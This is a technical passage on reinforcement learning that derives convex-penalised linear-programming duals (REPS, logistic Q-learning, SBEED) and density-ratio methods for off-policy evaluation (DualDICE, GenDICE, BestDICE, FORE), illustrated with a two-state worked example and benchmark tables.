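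In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the method roughly matched DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks, on most of five simple control tasks and did better at balancing a pole on a cart. The version for continuous actions beat the standard algorithm DDPG on four of five simulated robots. They suggest that minimising Q counteracts DDPG's tendency to overestimate values, but did not test this explanation separately. They also say that the method needs careful tuning.

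## Adding a convex penalty to the linear program

Lee and colleagues' log barrier adds a convex penalty to the value side of the linear program. Most work on regularisation penalises the occupancies instead, for straying from a reference distribution such as the data distribution d^D:

maximise Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) − α D_f(μ‖d^D) subject to the flow constraints and μ ≥ 0

The weight α is positive, and D_f is the f-divergence Σ d^D(s,a) f(μ(s,a)/d^D(s,a)), where f is a convex function. Two common choices are f(w) = ½(w−1)², which gives the χ² divergence, and f(w) = w log w, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

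In the original program, the Lagrangian is flat around the saddle point. Adding a strictly convex penalty curves it, so that a formula gives the best μ for any V. Substituting that formula leaves an unconstrained problem in V alone, which gradient descent can solve. However, the solution is optimal for the penalised objective rather than for the return.

### Convex conjugates

The convex conjugate of a function f is

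f*(y) = max_x [ xy − f(x) ]

For f(x) = ½x², the maximum is at x = y, so f*(y) = ½y². In general, the maximising x is the derivative of f* at y. The conjugate of f* is f, provided f is convex and meets mild conditions.

Fenchel–Rockafellar duality uses conjugates to turn one convex problem into another:

min_x [ f(x) + g(Ax) ] = max_y [ −f*(−Aᵀy) − g*(y) ]

If f* is differentiable and y solves the right-hand problem, the solution x is the derivative of f* at −Aᵀy. Setting g to zero where a constraint holds and to infinity elsewhere expresses that constraint. For the flow constraints, the conjugate of this g is linear and gives the term (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s).

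Linear programming duality is a special case of Fenchel duality. The value LP has inequality constraints because the conjugate of a linear function on x ≥ 0 is zero in one region and infinite outside it. If f is strictly convex, its conjugate rises smoothly instead.

### Deriving the penalised dual

Let δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s). This Bellman residual is the slack of the Bellman inequality with its sign reversed. Writing w(s,a) = μ(s,a)/d^D(s,a), the Lagrangian with the penalty is

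(1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) + Σ d^D(s,a) [ w(s,a) δ(s,a) − α f(w(s,a)) ]

For fixed V, each w(s,a) appears in only one bracket, so we can maximise the brackets separately. Define f₊*(y) = max over w ≥ 0 of wy − f(w). The largest value of each bracket is then α f₊*(δ/α), which leaves

minimise over V: (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) + α Σ d^D(s,a) f₊*(δ(s,a)/α)

The best w(s,a) is the derivative of f₊* at δ(s,a)/α. Nachum and Dai enforce w ≥ 0 with an extra multiplier for each state-action pair, and minimising over that multiplier gives the same problem.

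For χ², the expression wy − ½(w−1)² peaks at w = 1 + y, so

w = max(0, 1 + δ/α)

Each pair contributes δ + δ²/(2α) to the sum if δ is at least −α, and −α/2 otherwise.

For KL, the maximum is at w = exp(δ/α − 1), which is never negative. Adding a constant to all values multiplies every w by the same factor, and choosing the best constant makes the occupancies sum to 1. The problem becomes

minimise over V: (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) + α log Σ d^D(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/α)

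and μ(s,a) is proportional to d^D(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/α). The table shows how the two penalties weight a logged pair. The KL weights are relative to a pair with zero residual.

| Residual δ | χ², α = 1 | χ², α = 0.25 | KL, α = 1 | KL, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.65 | 7.39 |

The χ² penalty can set the probability of bad actions to exactly zero, whereas a KL penalty only makes them rare. *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that earlier work used a similar sparsifying effect, under the name Tsallis entropy, in problems with many actions.

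Some papers use f(w) = ½w² instead of ½(w−1)². The two penalties differ by a constant when the occupancies sum to 1, so they give the same policy, but every state value shifts by α/(1−γ). The weight formula also changes to max(0, δ/α), so using values from one convention in the other's formula gives wrong weights.

As α approaches zero, the penalty on a positive residual grows without bound and the penalty on a negative one vanishes, which recovers the value LP. At any larger α, V can violate the Bellman inequalities, so it need not be an upper bound on V*. As in the saddle-point methods, the gradient with respect to V(s) is the flow error at s, so if the gradient is far from zero, the μ from the formula is not yet the occupancy measure of any policy.

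### The penalty in the two-state example

Suppose the log contains the four state-action pairs of the example equally often. Solving the penalised program exactly gives these policies:

| Penalty | α | Probability of moving from state 1 | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 1 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| KL | 1 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| χ² | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.79 |
| KL | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.78 |
| χ² | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
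| KL | 0.1 | 0.998 | 1.80 |

With χ², any α up to 0.24 gives exactly the best policy, but the values can be poor estimates of future reward even when the weights are exactly right. At α = 0.2, V(1) = 13.44 and V(2) = 14.8, well below the true values of 18 and 20. The residuals for the four pairs, in the usual order, are −0.344, −0.12, 0.52 and −2.704, so the weights are 0, 0.4, 3.6 and 0. Multiplying these weights by 0.25 gives the optimal occupancies, 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.

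### Relative entropy policy search

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, introduced the KL version, known as REPS, for average rewards. They wanted to stop a policy update from discarding what earlier data had shown, for example by dropping all exploration after one good result. Their program puts a limit ε on the KL divergence instead of a penalty in the objective. The weight α is then the multiplier of that limit, and the algorithm finds it together with V by minimising

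αε + α log Σ d^D(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/α)

A discounted version also has the starting term. In the two-state example, a limit of ε = 0.32 corresponds to α = 1, and ε = 0.94 to α = 0.25. The best policy's divergence from the log is 1.06, so a limit above that has no effect. Rescaling the rewards requires changing α but not ε.

REPS represents V with features and repeats the update with new data from each policy. On three small problems, averaged over 150 runs, it learned faster than ordinary and natural policy gradients. Peters and colleagues also used it to choose among strokes for a simulated table-tennis robot. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, REPS could converge prematurely to a success rate of about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%. REPS still needs exploration, because the penalty keeps each policy close to what the previous one tried.

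Gradient descent only approximates the minimum over V, so the user needs to know how good the resulting policy is. Pacchiano, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS*, proved that with exact gradients, on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε²) steps give a policy within ε of optimal, where ε now stands for the error. With gradients estimated from samples, their bound rises to 1/((1−γ)⁸ε⁸), so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256 instead of by 4.

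### Penalising only the policy

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, compared the KL penalty with one that looks only at the action probabilities:

α Σ μ(s,a) log [ π(a|s) / π′(a|s) ]

Here π is the policy extracted from μ and π′ is a reference policy. They proved that this conditional entropy penalty is convex in μ, which is not obvious from the formula. It is not strictly convex, however. Doubling all the occupancies in a state doubles its penalty, so the penalty does not determine how much to visit each state. The dual therefore keeps one equation per state, which in discounted form is

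V(s) = α log Σ_a π′(a|s) exp( [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] / α )

This is the Bellman optimality equation with a smooth function in place of the maximum. Value iteration still converges on it.

Neu and colleagues used this to explain several algorithms that others had derived heuristically. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the method is mirror descent on the occupancies, and its policies converge to the true optimum even though α stays fixed. They showed that TRPO, a popular method for training neural-network policies, approximates this scheme and that its exact version converges to the optimal policy. But they argued that A3C, which adds an entropy bonus to policy gradients, may not converge because its objective changes between rounds.

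With the KL penalty, four rounds at α = 1 give the same occupancies as one round at α = 0.25 if each round is solved exactly, because the exponents add up. In the two-state example, the return therefore rises from 1.41 after one round to 1.78 after four.

### Logistic Q-learning

In each state, the REPS policy is proportional to d^D(s,a) exp(δ(s,a)/α). Because δ includes the expected value of the next state, the agent needs the transition probabilities even to run the finished policy. *Logistic Q-Learning* (Bas-Serrano, Curi and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement with an algorithm called Q-REPS.

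They use two copies of the occupancies, one for the flow out of each state and one for the flow into it, and require the copies to match. The multipliers of the matching constraints are action values Q. A KL penalty with weight α applies to one copy and a conditional entropy penalty with weight β to the other. (The paper writes both weights as inverses.) The dual is then

minimise over Q: (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) + α log Σ d^D(s,a) exp(Δ(s,a)/α)

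where Δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Q(s,a)

and V(s) = β log Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The new policy is proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), where π₀ is the previous policy, so the agent needs only Q to act. Bas-Serrano and colleagues call the objective the logistic Bellman error. It is convex in Q, and its gradient has an L1 norm of at most 2. The squared Bellman error that most deep reinforcement learning minimises has neither property, which is why practitioners often clip its gradients.

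In experiments on small standard problems, with 50 runs of each method, Q-REPS matched or beat DQN, two policy optimisation methods (PPO and VMPO) and a version of REPS. Most of these problems were tabular. For balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm trained only the last layer of a random neural network. The results therefore support the new objective but provide little evidence about training whole networks with it.

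### The bias from single next states

The penalised dual applies a nonlinear function to δ, which contains an average over next states. A log usually holds only one next state for each visit to a state-action pair, and applying the function to a δ computed from that single sample gives a biased estimate.

Suppose a residual is 0 or 2 with equal chance, depending on the next state, and α = 1. The correct term is the exponential of the mean, e¹ = 2.72. Averaging the exponentials of the samples instead gives (1 + 7.39)/2 = 4.19, as if the residual were 1.43 rather than 1. The equivalent residual would be 1.93 at α = 0.1, close to the larger value, 2, and 1.05 at α = 10. More data don't help, because the average converges to 4.19 when α = 1. With χ², away from the cut-off, the same mistake adds the variance of the residual divided by 2α.

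Bas-Serrano and colleagues built an MDP to show that the error makes the agent prefer risky actions. In the MDP's main state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 per step or take a risky action for a reward of 6. The risky action leads to a state where the reward is −3 per step and the agent leaves with probability one half at each step. The agent spends two steps there on average, so the risky action yields an average total of 6 − 6 = 0 over three steps. When the penalty was too weak, Q-REPS learned to take the risky action regardless of the number of samples, while a version with exact expectations learned to stay.

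Their theorem bounds the bias by 8B²/α when α is at least B, where B is a bound on the size of the residuals. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and action values up to 10, B is 20 and the bound is 3,200/α. Guaranteeing a bias of at most 0.1 would then require an α of at least 32,000, so the bound is more useful for explaining why the bias falls as α grows than for choosing α.

Averaging the residuals before applying the exponential reduces the bias. The sample-based version of REPS averages the residuals from all visits to the same state-action pair, but in a continuous state space the agent almost never visits a pair twice. A simulator can solve this problem by generating new next states for the logged pairs.

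### Removing the bias with a second dualisation

Without a simulator, the remedy is to write the curved function as a maximum again, using its own conjugate. For the exponential,

exp(y) = max over w > 0 of [ wy − w log w + w ]

The random y now appears only in the linear term wy, so one sample gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed w. In the example above, y averages 1 for the state-action pair, so using a single w gives the correct maximum, 2.72. If each sample could have its own w, the result would be 4.19 again. The weight must therefore depend on the state and action but not on the next state.

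Applying this to the whole dual gives

min over V, max over w ≥ 0: (1−γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) + E[ w(s,a) (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) − α f(w(s,a)) ]

where E averages over logged transitions. This is the Lagrangian from before we maximised over w. The learner can estimate it from single transitions but has to solve a min-max problem again. A min-max form is not enough by itself, though. Q-REPS also has one, but it gives each sampled transition its own weight, so its solution has the same bias.

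This saddle point is easier to find than the original program's, because the objective is now curved in w. In the earlier example with two positive occupancies, gradient steps of size 0.1 increased the distance to the saddle point by 0.5% a step. With a χ² penalty, α = 0.1 and uniform data, they spiral inwards instead, reducing the distance by about 3.6% a step.

Dai, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *SBEED*, applied the idea to the squared error of a smoothed Bellman equation, using x² = max over ν of (2νx − ν²). Neural networks can represent V, the policy and ν, and the algorithm provably converges to a point where the gradient is zero, though this may not be the best solution because the problem is not convex in the policy. If the network for ν cannot represent the true residuals, it introduces another error, so Dai and colleagues include a parameter that trades this error against the original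 bias. *Sharp Analysis of Smoothed Bellman Error Embedding* (2020) later proved that, if the function classes are rich enough, the statistical error with n logged transitions shrinks as 1/√n instead of the original 1/n^¼.

### Choosing α

Comparing the penalised solution with the best policy's occupancies μ* shows that the loss in normalised return is at most α D_f(μ*‖d^D). In the two-state example with KL and α = 0.25, this bound is 0.27 and the actual loss is 0.02. If the data cover n states and m actions evenly, the KL divergence of any μ is at most log(nm), so setting α = ε/log(nm) keeps the loss to at most ε. With 50 states and 50 actions, an α of about 0.013 keeps the loss to at most 0.1.

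This calculation assumes exact expectations. When they are estimated from samples, a small α increases the bias and can give a few lucky transitions most of the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², with sums over the logged transitions, helps detect this concentration. In the example with χ² and α = 0.2, 1,000 transitions have an effective sample size of about 305, which is harmless. If thousands of transitions have an effective sample size of ten, the policy depends on noise and α should be larger. If all the weights are close to 1, the penalty dominates and the policy hardly differs from the one that generated the log.

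Neu and colleagues tested both extremes on a grid with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, with the largest furthest away. The algorithms had to learn the transition probabilities, and each setting was run 20 times. With a very strong penalty, none of them reached even the reward of 50. With a very weak one, they settled on the 50 before discovering the 200. At intermediate strengths, they sometimes found the best path, except for a method that kept both the penalty and the reference policy fixed, which never did.

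The penalty should scale with the rewards, because multiplying both by ten leaves the policy unchanged. Bas-Serrano and colleagues set both of their weights to the average optimal return of each problem, a value users would normally have to guess. They also found that if β is too small, the action values in a state move so close together that estimation noise can reverse their order. A sensible procedure is to start with α near the typical reward per step, reduce it over several runs, and stop when the simulated return falls or the effective sample size drops sharply.

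### Objectives that no fixed reward can express

The derivation does not require a reward in the objective. An agent exploring without a task might maximise the entropy of its state occupancies, −Σ ν(s) log ν(s), which is largest when it spends equal time in every state. An agent imitating a demonstrator might minimise the KL divergence between its occupancies and the demonstrator's. Both problems are convex in μ, but *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) points out that they are generally not convex in the policy.

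Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues proved in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021) that for some of these objectives, no fixed reward r(s,a) has the same set of optimal policies. Some deterministic policy is optimal for any reward function, whereas an entropy objective may have no deterministic optimal policy. In the two-state example, the entropy is largest when the agent spends half its discounted time in each state, but the deterministic policies spend 100%, 10% or 53% of that time in state 1. A reward can make the half-and-half policy optimal only by making other policies optimal too. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) restates the result for inverse problems, where an observer tries to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour.

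The same happens in imitation learning. Suppose the demonstrator follows the earlier one-in-eleven policy, whose occupancies are the average of those of two other policies, staying in state 1 forever and moving immediately. Any reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal also makes those two policies optimal.

A reward that changes during training can solve the problem. Zahavy and colleagues use convex conjugates to turn the problem into a game in which one player sets the reward and the other finds a good policy for it. The simplest choice of reward is the negative gradient of the minimised objective at the average of the occupancies so far. When the goal is to maximise state entropy, this reward is −log ν(s) up to a constant, so it is higher in rarely visited states.

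In the example, suppose the first policy moves to state 2 and stays there, with state occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9. The rewards become 2.30 in state 1 and 0.11 in state 2, so the next policy stays in state 1. The average occupancies are now 0.55 and 0.45, so state 2 has the higher reward and the policy switches back. After nine rounds, the average is exactly one half each. The policy extracted from the average occupancies moves from state 1 with probability one in nine and then stays in state 2. Each individual policy is poor, with an entropy of 0 or 0.33 compared with the maximum of 0.69, so a user has to keep the average and not just the latest policy.

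Zahavy and colleagues showed that many existing methods, including GAIL, are instances of this game. GAIL learns to imitate a demonstrator by training a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and using the classifier's output as a reward. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) uses the same kind of changing reward to find policies that behave differently from one another but all earn nearly the best return. Nachum and Dai point out that imitation can also work from logged data alone. If the demonstrator's data serve as d^D and the reward is zero, the penalised program finds the policy whose occupancies are closest to the demonstrator's.

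A convex penalty restricts the choice of learning algorithm. Milosevic and Scherf note that Q-learning does not work without changes, because the Bellman optimality equation no longer describes the best policy. Actor-critic methods, which improve the policy in small steps, need only the current gradient as a reward, so they suit penalized objectives as well as they suit ordinary rewards.

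## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

A hospital may want to know how well a new treatment policy would work before using it on patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return without running it, using a log that other policies produced. Its inputs are the target policy π, logged transitions (s, a, r, s′) and a sample of starting states. Because π is fixed, the evaluation LP has only one feasible occupancy measure, so a convex penalty can make the search easier without changing the answer.

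### Multiplying probabilities along a trajectory

Importance sampling multiplies the return of each logged trajectory by the product of π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) over its steps, where π_D is the policy that generated the log. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of π's value if, in each state, π_D has a nonzero probability of taking any action that π might take.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example chose its actions at random, and the target is the best policy, which moves to state 2 and stays there. Over ten steps, one trajectory in 1,024 matches the target's choices. That trajectory gets a weight of 1,024 and all the others get zero. At γ = 0.9, covering 99% of the discounted weight takes 44 steps, and about one trajectory in 18 trillion matches the target for that long.

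Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an error bound for importance sampling proportional to √(Cᴴ/n) for n trajectories of H steps, where C is the largest one-step ratio. The bound stays moderate only if C exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H, so π must be very close to π_D. They point out that the same exponential growth occurs in an MDP with one state and two actions, even though a modest log is enough to evaluate any policy there. Importance sampling treats every action sequence as a separate case, although all the sequences pass through the same state. The advantage of this approach is that it works even when the agent observes only part of the state.

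### One ratio for each state-action pair

The alternative is to reweight single transitions by the density ratio w(s,a) = μ^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a). The normalised return is then the average of w(s,a) × r over the log. A randomly acting agent in the example visits the four pairs equally often in the long run, which gives these ratios for the best policy:

| Pair | Share of the log | Occupancy under π | Ratio w | Reward | w × reward |
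|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, move | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 0.25 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 2, move | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average reward in the log is 0.75. The reweighted average is 7.2/4 = 1.8, the correct return.

The largest ratio, 3.6, is the policy's coverage coefficient. Because the ratios average 1, their average square is at most this coefficient, so the noise in the estimate does not grow exponentially with the horizon. With the exact ratios and 1,000 independent transitions, the standard error is about 0.1. Dividing by the sum of the sampled ratios instead of 1,000 reduces the standard error to 0.016, because the estimate then depends much less on how often (2,stay) appears in the sample.

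The log's coverage still limits what we can estimate from it. If (2,stay) made up 1% of the log, its ratio would be 90. If it never appeared, the ratio would be undefined, and no reweighting could recover the return.

The remaining problem is to estimate w. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier methods that used the flow constraints but needed π_D's probability of choosing each logged action. Dividing by these probabilities adds noise, and they may be unavailable because logs often mix several unknown policies.

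### Deriving DualDICE from the evaluation LP

Writing μ as d^D × w in the evaluation LP, multiplying the flow constraint for each state-action pair by an arbitrary number ν(s,a) and adding the results gives

E_D[ w(s,a) (ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′)) ] = (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

Here E_D averages over the log, and the actions a′ and a₀ are drawn from π. The ratios are correct exactly when this equation holds for every function ν. The log and the sample of starting states are enough to estimate both sides, and π_D does not appear in either.

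The constraints alone determine w, so DualDICE can replace the reward with −½E_D[w²], which leads to the saddle-point problem

min over ν, max over w: E_D[ w(s,a) (ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′)) − ½w(s,a)² ] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

For fixed ν, the best w(s,a) is ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)], the Bellman residual of ν in a problem with no rewards. Substituting it leaves

minimise over ν: ½E_D[ (ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)])² ] − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

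The first term pulls ν towards zero and the second pushes it up at the start. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to each ν(s,a) is zero. This condition is the flow constraint for that pair, so the residuals of ν are the density ratios. In the example, ν is 29.52, 32.8, 36 and 29.52 for the four pairs in the usual order. The residual for (2,stay) is 36 − 0.9 × 36 = 3.6, and the residual for (1,move) is 32.8 − 0.9 × 36 = 0.4.

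In practice, DualDICE keeps the saddle-point form and trains separate functions for ν and w, which avoids the bias caused by having only one sampled next state per transition. Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the estimated return by the sum of an approximation error, an optimisation error and a term that shrinks as 1/√N with N transitions. If the last term were the only one, halving the bound on the root-mean-square error would take 16 times as much data.

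They tested DualDICE with 20 random seeds per setting. On Taxi, a small tabular task they solved exactly with matrix operations, it was about as accurate as an earlier flow-based method. With neural networks, DualDICE came close to the true return on a pole-balancing task (Cartpole) and a simulated robot arm (Reacher), while the earlier method had high variance on Cartpole and was too unstable to learn on Reacher. They used a penalty of ⅓|w|³ for both control tasks because it had worked better than ½w² on a simple navigation task.

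### GenDICE, GradientDICE and minimax weight learning

DualDICE requires γ below 1 because, without discounting, w = 0 satisfies every flow constraint. *GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) instead minimises a divergence between the two sides of the flow constraints and requires the ratios to average 1. The method also handles other long-run averages, such as PageRank computed from a fixed sample of links.

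GenDICE keeps the ratios non-negative, for example by squaring the output of a network. *GradientDICE* (2020) gives a small example where this squaring makes the gradient zero at a wrong solution, in which all the ratios are zero. Small disturbances push the search away from that point, but its existence means that a zero gradient does not guarantee a correct answer. GradientDICE drops the squaring and uses linear functions, which makes the problem convex in one set of variables and concave in the other and allows a convergence guarantee.

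Masatoshi Uehara and Nan Jiang's minimax weight learning drops both the reward and the penalty. It finds the w that minimises the largest flow error over a class of test functions ν. Nachum and Dai report that leaving out the reward makes optimisation much easier in practice, but the objective is again linear in each of w and ν.

### One objective for all the variants

Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020) showed in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* that all these methods are versions of the Lagrangian of the evaluation LP, with different terms included. The multiplier is an action value Q, which equals −ν when the objective omits the reward. They also identified a new combination of terms, BestDICE.

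| Method | Penalised variable | Reward in objective | w ≥ 0 enforced | Average w = 1 enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualDICE | w | no | no | no |
| GenDICE | Q | no | yes | yes |
| GradientDICE | Q | no | no | yes |
| Minimax weight learning | neither | no | no | no |
| BestDICE | w | optional | yes | yes |

A solution gives three estimates of the return. The value estimate is (1−γ) times the average Q at the start, plus the multiplier of the averaging constraint if there is one. The ratio estimate is the average of w × r, and the Lagrangian estimate combines the two. Exact solutions of the two-state example show that penalties bias the three estimates differently.

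With the reward included and a penalty of (α/2)E_D[w²], the flow constraints still hold exactly, so the ratio estimate is 1.8 for any α. But Q is now computed for the reward r − αw, so the value estimate is 1.8 − 3.28α, which is −1.48 at α = 1. A penalty of (α/2)E_D[Q²] instead relaxes the flow constraints, so w can violate them when this increases the estimated reward. The ratio estimate becomes 1.8 + 320.6α, so even α = 0.001 raises it to 2.12. Yang and colleagues proved that, when w and Q are represented as full tables, the ratio estimate is unbiased in six of their eight combinations of penalty, reward and sign constraint, and the value estimate in only one.

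Yang and colleagues compared the choices on a grid, Cartpole and Reacher, using linear functions and neural networks and logs from two behaviour policies. The ratio estimate was consistently the most accurate. Multiplying the rewards by 10 or 100, or adding 5 or 10 to them, kept the value estimate from converging in the same number of updates but hardly affected the ratio estimate. Penalising w worked better than penalising Q, and including the reward helped slightly. Both constraints on w improved stability, even though they are redundant at γ < 1. They therefore recommend using the ratio estimate, penalising w, and including the reward and both constraints.

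Eliminating w and minimising over Q alone reduced variance on the grid and improved accuracy on Cartpole, but gave biased estimates on Reacher, which has continuous actions. The paper suggests this approach only when actions are discrete and transitions are nearly deterministic.

### Combining values and ratios

Without penalties, the Lagrangian estimate is

(1−γ) E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + E_D[ w(s,a) (r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)) ]

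The second term uses the logged rewards to correct the value estimate. The formula gives the correct return if either w or Q is exact, even if the other is wrong, a property called double robustness. In general, the error is the product of the error in w and the Bellman residual of Q, averaged over the logged data.

Suppose Q is 2 too high for every pair in the example and w(2,stay) is 3.2 instead of 3.6. The value estimate is then 2.0 and the ratio estimate is 1.6, each 0.2 away from the true value of 1.8. Every Bellman residual of Q is −0.2 and the ratios average 0.9, so the combined estimate is 2.0 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.82.

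The combined estimate can also be worse than the ratio estimate alone. Setting Q to zero gives the ratio estimate, so adding a fitted Q helps only if its residuals are smaller than the rewards where w is wrong. This may explain why Yang and colleagues found that the Lagrangian estimate had a higher variance than the ratio estimate and was generally no more accurate. They attribute this to bias in both w and Q, which meant that neither could cancel the other's error.

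### What fitted Q-evaluation and ratio methods assume

The standard way to estimate Q from a log is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). It starts with any Q, computes r + γQ(s′,a′) for every logged transition, fits a new Q to these targets by regression, and repeats. Jiang and Xie explain that realizability of Q^π doesn't guarantee that this works. The usual guarantee requires Bellman completeness, meaning that the function class also contains the Bellman update of each of its members. Without it, errors can grow from one regression to the next, as in the earlier runaway-weight example.

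Minimax ratio methods avoid this assumption, but their test functions must be rich enough to detect the flow errors that candidate ratios can produce. Otherwise, errors can cancel out and go undetected, as in Bas-Serrano and Neu's three-state counterexample.

*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, July 2026) proposed FORE, a method that needs only the true ratio to lie in its class. FORE puts the current ratios into the right side of the flow constraints, fits new ratios to the result, and repeats. In the example, if every ratio starts at 1, the first round gives 2.2 for (1,move) and 1.8 for (2,stay), and the second gives the exact values, 0.4 and 3.6. Each exact update multiplies the KL divergence from the true occupancies by at most γ. FORE also measures its fitting error by KL divergence, so the fitting step preserves this convergence.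 FQE needs completeness because it measures its fitting error under the data distribution, while its Bellman update is stable under the target policy's occupancies.

FORE models the logarithm of the ratio, so its main guarantee requires π to visit every logged pair at least sometimes. The guarantee does not cover the best policy in the example, which never takes two of the logged actions, although the exact iteration works for that policy.

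A second version of FORE handles missing coverage by counting only the occupancy before the policy first reaches a pair that the log does not cover. If rewards are non-negative, this gives a lower bound on the return. In the example without (2,stay) in the log, only the occupancy of 0.1 on (1,move) remains, and the lower bound is zero. This bound is useless, but the user can see from the remaining occupancy that the log supports only a tenth of the policy's discounted time.

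### Benchmark results

In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (September 2026), Biswas, Li and Zhu compare evaluation methods on a simulated linear system, a partially observed system and four robot-arm tasks, with γ = 0.9 and 100 repetitions each. Their own method, Mixed-AC, fits state values by testing Bellman residuals over one and two steps against learned test functions. They score FQE on its squared error at individual states and the ratio methods on the squared error of the overall return.

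| Environment | FQE, states | Mixed-AC, states | DualDICE, return | GenDICE, return | BestDICE, return | Mixed-AC, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.120 | 1.783 | 0.004 | 0.047 |
| Partially observed | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.126 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Open door | 0.695 | 0.084 | 0.641 | 0.125 | 0.436 | 0.115 |
| Open drawer | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.165 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.077 |
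| Press button | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Open faucet | 1.957 | 0.144 | 0.826 | 0.324 | 0.693 | 0.159 |

The state-value column for Mixed-AC uses only one-step residuals, because choosing the best mixture would require knowing the true errors. FQE did much better on the linear system but worse everywhere else, including by a factor of more than ten on the faucet task.

FQE can't be compared directly with the ratio methods because they are scored differently. However, errors at individual states can partly cancel in an average, so if the test states are representative of the starting states, FQE's squared error for the return is at most its error in the table. That would put it ahead of DualDICE in four of the six environments.

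BestDICE beat DualDICE in five environments but lost to GenDICE in five, so Yang and colleagues' recommendation does not reliably hold on new tasks. GenDICE had by far the largest error on the linear system. Choosing a method from the log alone is hard because there is no observed return to compare the estimates with. Biswas and colleagues had the same problem within their own method, where none of the validation rules they tried consistently found the best mixture of residuals.

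### Calibrating the ratios

A fitted w may rank the state-action pairs correctly but have the wrong scale. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, August 2026) presents a correction that works with any ratio estimator. A fitted ratio is calibrated if the total flow into the pairs with that ratio, divided by their total share of the log, equals the ratio. The method runs FORE on the fitted ratios, allowing only transformations that preserve their order. When an update would reverse the order of neighbouring values, the method pools them.

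Suppose the fitted ratios in the example are 0.1, 1, 2 and 0.1. Their order is right, but the estimated return is 1.025. The method starts again from a ratio of 1 everywhere, and the first update gives 0, 2.2, 1.8 and 0. Since (2,stay) must not rank below (1,move), the method pools the two and gives both a ratio of 2. The second update gives the exact ratios, 0, 0.4, 3.6 and 0. If the original estimate had ranked (1,move) above (2,stay), the method would have stopped at a ratio of 2 for both, with an estimated return of 1.

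The tests used twelve combinations of log and target policy from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot data, and four behaviour policies on Cartpole. The table shows the average absolute error in the return before and after calibration. NeuralDICE uses the settings that Yang and colleagues recommend.

| Estimator | D4RL before | D4RL after | Cartpole before | Cartpole after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
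| FORE with neural networks | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.057 |
| Average | 2.99 | 0.710 | 0.176 | 0.110 |

About 90% of the average improvement on D4RL, a fall from 2.99 to 0.710, comes from NeuralDICE, which failed badly before calibration. Each estimator used the same hyperparameters on every task, and better tuning might have prevented some of the failures. Some of the gain may also come from combining models, because the calibrated version takes the median of ten models trained on different parts of the log, while the uncalibrated version is a single model.

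Calibration made FORE less accurate on both benchmarks, even though it greatly reduced FORE's calibration error. On D4RL, uncalibrated FORE was slightly more accurate than any calibrated estimator. Calibration therefore seems most useful when the estimator shows clear signs of a wrong scale and the log covers the policy well.

### Checking an estimate

The true return is unknown, but several checks can expose a bad w. The simplest is the average ratio, which should be close to 1. A more thorough check is the flow residual for a test function g, ideally one that the estimator did not use in training and on data held out from fitting:

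(1−γ) E[g(s₀,a₀)] + γE_D[w(s,a) g(s′,a′)] − E_D[w(s,a) g(s,a)]

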